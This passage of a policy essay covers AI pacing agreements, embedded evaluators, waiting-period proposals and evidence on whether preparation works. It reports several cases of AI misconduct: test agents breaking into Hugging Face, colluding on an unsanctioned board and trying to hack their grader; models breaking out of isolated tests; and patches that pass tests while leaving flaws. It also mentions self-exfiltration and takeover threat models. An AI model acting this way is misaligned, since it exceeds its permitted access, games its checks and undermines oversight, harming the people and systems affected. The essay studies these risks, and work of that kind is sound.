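- A *voluntary promise* commits whoever makes it, but no outsider checks it.
- A *checked promise* lets outsiders see whether a company or government keeps its word, but carries no legal penalty.
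- A *binding rule* is a law or treaty that punishes those who break it.

Hoffman's team found that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with treaties that worked. At the end of 2026, there was little such enforcement for AI. Companies had made many promises, but outsiders could check only a few of them. The binding rules covered safety plans and incident reports, not the pace of development.

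### Early pledges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no leading developer stopped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, which would have left researchers with little to study in the extra time.

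In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release and protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth the following July (White House, 2024). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on their public disclosures. The average score was 53% and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights. Some may have better security than they disclose, so the scores partly measure openness, but a rival deciding whether to trust a promise has only the same public evidence.

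At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the closest any group of companies has come to promising to stop. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

The Trump administration began with a hands-off policy and later moved towards testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). By August it had finished a framework for voluntary reviews but would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The government also intervened directly in June, when it took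 Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). It can evidently hold back a product, but pacing would require it to reach the research inside the companies as well.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

Also in June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had called for a global agreement to temporarily pause or slow frontier development. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days earlier, and quoted a sceptic who predicted that Elon Musk "would never slow down".

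A broader call followed on 28 July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and political means of controlling the speed of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and the number later reached 1,386.

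The statement is mainly useful as evidence for the sceptic's first premise. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, who know that pressure better than outside theorists do.

The statement may also have slightly weakened the pressure it described. In a trust dilemma, a developer holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A developer that sees its rivals' chief scientists among the signatories has a little more reason to expect cooperation. But signing required them to give up almost nothing. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence,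 also warned that pacing works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### The Hugging Face incident

That same month, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

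Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He accepts that the economic damage was minimal and that nobody was hurt. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The case for alarm therefore depends on a forecast that capabilities will grow faster than developers' control over them.

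Evidence like the Hugging Face incident can change an optimistic developer's mind. Anthropic and Meta disclosed less severe incidents of their own, which made it harder for any developer to dismiss the problem as one rival's carelessness. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

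1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside assessors ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

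Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step needs government help, partly because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Parekh lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and, despite the prediction in June, Elon Musk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

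These endorsements were only calls for action, and neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, asked why companies needed Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

Sacks was right that a company can slow itself down, and Anthropic soon did. But in Gan's model, one company's restraint only partly slows its rivals, and the executives were asking for help slowing them further.

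### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they agreed developers should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks systems in unintended ways
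- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by covering behaviour inside a company before release, including an outside check, and bringing in Huang. But it creates no legal requirements, and its four layers concern safety controls rather than speed, so a company could satisfy all of them and still race.

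Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Sacks presents it as proof that the companies are taking responsibility. News from the same day is an argument against self-policing. During an OpenAI product launch, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

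### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the clearest example of outsiders checking a company's promises. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

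Evaluators of this kind could solve a part of the research problem that satellites and chip counts cannot. Someone who works inside a company can see which model its researchers use and what its chips are used for. If the company had promised to wait before using a new model for research, an embedded evaluator would have a reasonable chance of noticing if it broke that promise.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, in which supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish criticism, as it has done with Anthropic's risk report, but it cannot fine a company or stop a training run.

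Anthropic could also end the arrangement, which it entered voluntarily. That would be embarrassing, and rivals would take it as a warning, so the promise is more credible than one that nobody checks. Still, redactions limit what rivals can learn from the arrangement. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, and a competitor would want that evidence before agreeing to slow down.

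### The law Amodei proposed in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law that would make several of these promises binding. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

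The most novel part is a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

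Two analyses used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would delay AI milestones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the delay to the full automation of AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence.

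| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The eventual delay can be longer than the wait itself because the wait applies again to every new AI model. The delay is still fairly short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. These figures are highly uncertain and come from a single model of AI progress.

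Lifland's estimate for the longer wait is also generous, because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones. This would be harder if the rule compared each model with the last one to complete its wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

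Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed waiting period would not provide that much time. The rule as he first described it would, by itself, add perhaps four months. His proposal would also let an agency impose a much longer wait, which might be enough.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

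The November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The delay is a useful test of what one company can achieve without an agreement, because Anthropic gave dates and outsiders have tried to estimate the effect.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

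Anthropic's other research continued, including work on building better models, so Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A run that starts in January can use what researchers learn in the meantime, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model.

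A six-week delay in using a new model can set a company's research back by only a few days, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than the current one. Over 42 days without it, the company would lose about two and a half days' worth of research. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the company would lose 21 days' worth and need two weeks with the new model to make it up. The effect of such a delay is therefore small while each model is a modest improvement on the last, and grows as AI takes over more of the research.

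Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be correct, since Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between competitors, and Lifland was comparing it with the date at which AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic may have given up a meaningful part of its lead while barely slowing the field, as one would expect from the first premise.

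The delay may still reduce risk if the extra weeks produce a better aligned model or make the weights harder to steal. As mitigation, the delay could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days, but nobody has estimated that benefit.

Outsiders also cannot be sure the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety was a real sacrifice, and a third said an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

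ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day price change can have many causes, but the rise is some evidence that markets will not always penalise restraint.

OpenAI had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. So two leading competitors held back in the same autumn without an agreement, but each was dealing with its own safety problems or standards, and neither promised to wait for the other.

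### Regulatory capture and the case for stopping

Sacks described the November plan as *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people on the same day as Amodei's essay, and that Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable when the largest companies in an industry all ask for regulation, because audits and embedded evaluators would cost a start-up a larger share of its revenue. Karpf adds that Amodei's worry led him to ask for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

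Some details of the proposal fit this explanation badly. The waiting period would mostly restrict the leaders, since their new models advance the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights Amodei's insistence that obeying the law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted protection would more likely ask for a single weak national rule and immunity from liability. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, which would remove much of the advantage to large ones. Even if a rule benefits Anthropic, it can still reduce the danger.

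Other critics think Amodei proposed far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. He would have it resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as it can.

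Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. If Anthropic thinks things would go well 80% of the time with Anthropic in the lead but only 60% with anyone else, it would expect dropping out to make the world more dangerous. But every developer can think this about itself, and if they all do, each will keep going because it believes that is safer. This reasoning therefore supports a common rule more than it supports any one company continuing to race.

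### The China objection

A common objection to any American slowdown is that it would let China catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, including tighter chip controls. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Finke puts it at about seven months.

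Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by less than the length of the wait. American companies could probably accept the rule and stay ahead, so the objection is weak against the law Amodei proposed, but much stronger against the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

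The lead might last longer than these figures suggest if an American slowdown also slowed China, as Lifland and colleagues expect. Their argument depends on Chinese companies copying American work, partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Amodei's security measures would make this copying harder, which should increase the American lead but also reduce how much an American slowdown would slow China.

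### Agreements between governments

The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Parekh summed up the official response to Amodei's September essay as "Washington and Beijing pass".

Later that month Trump hosted Xi for a state visit, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote. A hotline could be useful because a government that learns of an accident from the country where it happened is less likely to mistake it for an attack, but it sets no limits on AI and allows no inspections. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles, and AI negotiators may have less time than that.

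China may also find the proposed terms unattractive. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while keeping export controls, so Chinese leaders would have to accept limits on AI even though their companies still could not buy the best American chips. Henry Wallace similarly criticized the order of steps in the Baruch Plan. Offering to relax some controls in return for inspections would be more balanced, but it would also give China more computing power.

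Wider forums include both countries but require less of them. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Every government can exchange views there, including those of countries with no frontier developers, but the dialogue has no power to set limits or inspect anyone.

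Britain wants to go a little further. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 suits this better than the UN because it is smaller, and it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and cannot punish its members, so the compact would most likely be a voluntary promise. It is still only a proposal, and its announced subjects do not include the pace of AI development.

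Most of the rules that already bind AI companies come from single governments. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York will add similar requirements in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of these laws limits the pace of AI development, but each makes companies produce information that a future agreement on pace would need.

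In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports the forecast of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by law, will delay by at least a year the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. On that estimate, pacing will probably give people less than an extra year to prepare for such systems.

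## What preparation for advanced AI covers and how well it works

The sceptic's fourth premise is that preparation lowers the risk enough to be worth relying on. Preparation does not have to work perfectly, because even a moderately good defence is better than an agreement that nobody signs. But the word covers very different kinds of work:

- *Making models safer*: training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping criminals or acting against its developer's wishes.
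- *Hardening targets*: repairing software, screening DNA orders and otherwise making attacks harder before anyone attempts them.
- *Responding to incidents*: noticing that something has gone wrong and containing it.
- *Recovering*: restoring power, food supplies and institutions afterwards.

People respond and recover after harm begins, but the plans, staff and stockpiles they need have to exist beforehand. Nearly all measurements so far of how well preparation works concern fixing software flaws, and success there may not carry over to an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody controls.

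### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe extinction as a disaster that gets past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive to rebuild. The chance that a particular danger causes extinction is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

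where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. With invented values of 20%, 50% and 10%, the total is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%.

Halving any one factor halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times extra money could halve each factor, rather than how many percentage points it could remove. In the example, taking five points off *g* lowers the total only from 1% to 0.9%, while taking five points off *e* lowers it to 0.5%. The first improvements to any layer are usually the cheapest, so a large budget is best spread across all three. The exception is a layer almost certain to fail. Once a large asteroid has hit, for instance, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so it makes more sense to pay for deflecting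 asteroids and securing food.

Safer AI models and hardened targets are mostly forms of prevention, as an agreement on the pace of AI would be. Under the layered model of risk, the sceptic has a good argument, because decent response and resilience can make up for weak prevention. In the example, these two later layers together reduce the risk twentyfold.

That argument fails if the same adversary can defeat both later layers. Suppose the adversary is so capable that *g* and *e* are each 90%. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%. The formula still works, but estimating *g* and *e* from ordinary disasters would make the answer 16 times too low. Such an adversary could account for most of the overall risk even if it were rare. If it caused one catastrophe in ten and the rest were ordinary, the overall risk would be about 2.5%, with nearly two-thirds of it coming from the adversary.

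Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognised this problem. They use the term *agency risk* for a danger in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. They point out that such an actor could anticipate survivors' plans. One of their examples is an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals.

The model also leaves out interactions between layers, such as an emergency measure that slows the search for a cure, and it covers only extinction. If people survived in shelters while AI systems controlled the rest of the world, the third layer would have held, but humanity would still have lost most of its prospects.

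### Safer models

A developer can make its own models safer without anyone else's agreement. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use filters called *classifiers* to block some of the requests the model would have answered, and monitor for misbehaviour when its own staff use the model. These measures all need reliable tests, and they protect people only from the models of developers who use them.

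The safeguards are unreliable. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical skills relevant to weapons, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. A developer may also fail to notice that a safeguard isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security professionals, reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk.

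The best outside evidence on how much safety work achieves comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. Anthropic was least confident in its safeguards where they would be needed most, judging that a catastrophe from a model whose hidden misalignment affected all its behaviour was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

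Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

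The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. The review's conclusion weakens the case for relying on preparation. If the models were safe mainly because they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection will weaken with every new model unless the safeguards improve just as quickly.

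There are already signs of this in AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by speeding up AI development, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold meant to provide an early warning. Anthropic's models now score so well on the company's best task-based tests that the tests can no longer show how much the models have improved.

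### The adaptation buffer

One company's safeguards don't apply to a rival's model, and safeguards are least effective on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain to remove them. The developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it. Hardening therefore has to happen during the adaptation buffer, the period before models as capable as today's leaders become widely available.

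Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Finke's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months falls within that range. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 3-month lead would give frontier models horizons nearly twice as long as those of open-weight models, and a 12-month lead would make them ten times as long.

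Faster progress can also shorten the buffer. If open models always stayed one doubling of the time horizon behind the leading models, they would trail by seven months at the older rate of growth and by 3.6 months at the newer rate. The buffer can end sooner if someone steals a model's weights, and there is no buffer if a developer publishes a leading model's weights on the first day.

Whether a few months is enough depends on the defence. A programmer can sometimes repair a software flaw in a day. But the financial company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which would use up the buffer at the short end of the range. Building a vaccine factory or replacing a power grid's control systems takes much longer.

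In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use the buffer before open models catch up. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. If open models were three months behind, defenders would have until July before attackers got something comparable, or until April 2027 if the lag was twelve months.

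### Finding flaws and fixing them

Cybersecurity should be a favourable test for preparation. Defenders can search their own code for flaws before attackers do, repairs are easy to copy, and defenders don't need a rival's cooperation. AI has also become much better at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found less than 20% of the flaws in a standard academic test at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026.

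Finding a software flaw is only the first step in fixing it. In Glasswing's work on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, a Claude model first identifies possible flaws. An outside security firm tries to reproduce some of them and discards false alarms, while the rest go forward without this check. Anthropic reports the flaws privately to the software's maintainers, who have to write and release a repair, called a *patch*. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the patch.

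Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. A message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the totals from May, so readers can see how the later steps have changed since then.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
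|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week over this period, while Anthropic reported about 150. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

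The true backlog is smaller, because many reports do not describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Assessing false reports still takes time that maintainers could have spent on repairs.

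Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, maintainers can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, was harsher in its November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September, and called the numbers damning. Anthropic's dashboard showed 208 additional patches over roughly the same period. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German technology site, explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger,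 while the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a patch. The dashboard's count is the better measure of repairs, but it is only an eighth of the reports.

The public totals also leave out the flaws that Glasswing's corporate partners fixed in their own products. In an early progress report, Anthropic wrote that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These examples come from the programme's sponsor, but they are plausible because a large software company, unlike a volunteer working in the evenings, can assign more engineers to the work.

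People are therefore the main bottleneck. Anthropic says that human review limits how quickly it can report flaws, and maintainers then have to check the reports and write the patches. AI could take over more of this work, but early results were poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complicated, serious flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six difficult cases are a small sample, and the result may already be out of date because newer models have replaced both.

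### Whether attackers have gained

The number of recorded software vulnerabilities has risen sharply. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November, while another count found 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches. Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders can only repair the ones they know about, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as dangerous.

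Attacks are a better measure of danger. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a stable share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. But the total has doubled, so the same share means twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. The figure for 2026 could also grow as attackers start to exploit the most recently published flaws.

Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws but see a similar trend. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that they found 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning known flaws into working attacks, and think AI may be making this easier. A published patch can endanger those who are slow to install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Software makers'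 preparation therefore helps a hospital only if the hospital installs patches promptly.

Attackers use so few of the flaws that security teams don't have to fix them all at once. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises teams to prioritize flaws by evidence of exploitation, the system's exposure and the damage an attack would do, rather than by severity scores alone.

So far, AI seems to have helped defenders more than attackers. A VulnCheck researcher reached that conclusion in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But nobody knows how many of the rest would have been found and exploited if Anthropic had not reported them, so Glasswing's effect could be large or small. The low rate of exploitation is also limited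 reassurance, because an attacker may need only one good flaw to enter a network.

Defenders can also use *formal verification*, which avoids the endless search for individual flaws. A programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and a computer checks every step. Writing such proofs used to be slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

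A proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it assumes. One of these proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or stolen passwords. Within those limits, it rules out a whole class of attacks however clever the attacker is, while most other defences become less effective as attackers improve. If AI keeps making proofs easier to produce, defenders could eventually gain a lasting advantage in the most important software, though 123 libraries are a small start.

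### Responding and recovering

People can't contain an incident until they notice it, which can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when it was collecting records to share with METR. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. A seven-month delay could be disastrous if a dangerous system were spreading during that time.

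Companies have done less to prepare for such failures than to prevent them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out when each company will stop or restrict its own model, but not how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together after an accident. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself, and it is unclear how dangerous the model is and who should act.

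Mengesha thinks these preparations are scarce because whoever pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose an emergency team would cost a company $10 million a year and prevent $100 million of expected damage, of which the company would suffer $5 million. The company would lose money on the team, even though the total benefit to society would far exceed the cost. Rivals may therefore pay for too little mitigation, even though it can work without an agreement among them.

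Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each company, cloud provider and agency would file a plan saying what it would do, what would trigger the action and what resources it would commit. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and run drills. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. Mengesha borrows the idea from nuclear safety and disease control, where countries agree in advance how to report and classify an emergency.

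There is even less evidence about recovery. Recovery would need backup power, stores of food and medicine, and institutions that can operate without their usual computers. Most of these would be useful in any large disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence on how well societal resilience measures work against harms from AI. It also describes a broader dilemma for governments, which may commit to measures that don't work if they act early, or be unprepared if they wait for proof. A few months later the Singapore Consensus made resilience one of its four main research areas because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough, but this area is still mostly a list of work to be done.

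### When the adversary is more capable than the defenders

The main reason to doubt that preparation is enough for the worst dangers is that most of these defences assume an attacker with roughly human abilities. A patch stops a criminal who was counting on one flaw, and DNA screening stops someone who has no other source of DNA. An AI system far more capable than the people defending against it could look for many weaknesses at once and interfere with the response and the recovery. In the layered model, *g* and *e* would then both be close to 100%, so spending more to reduce them would achieve little and safety would depend almost entirely on prevention.

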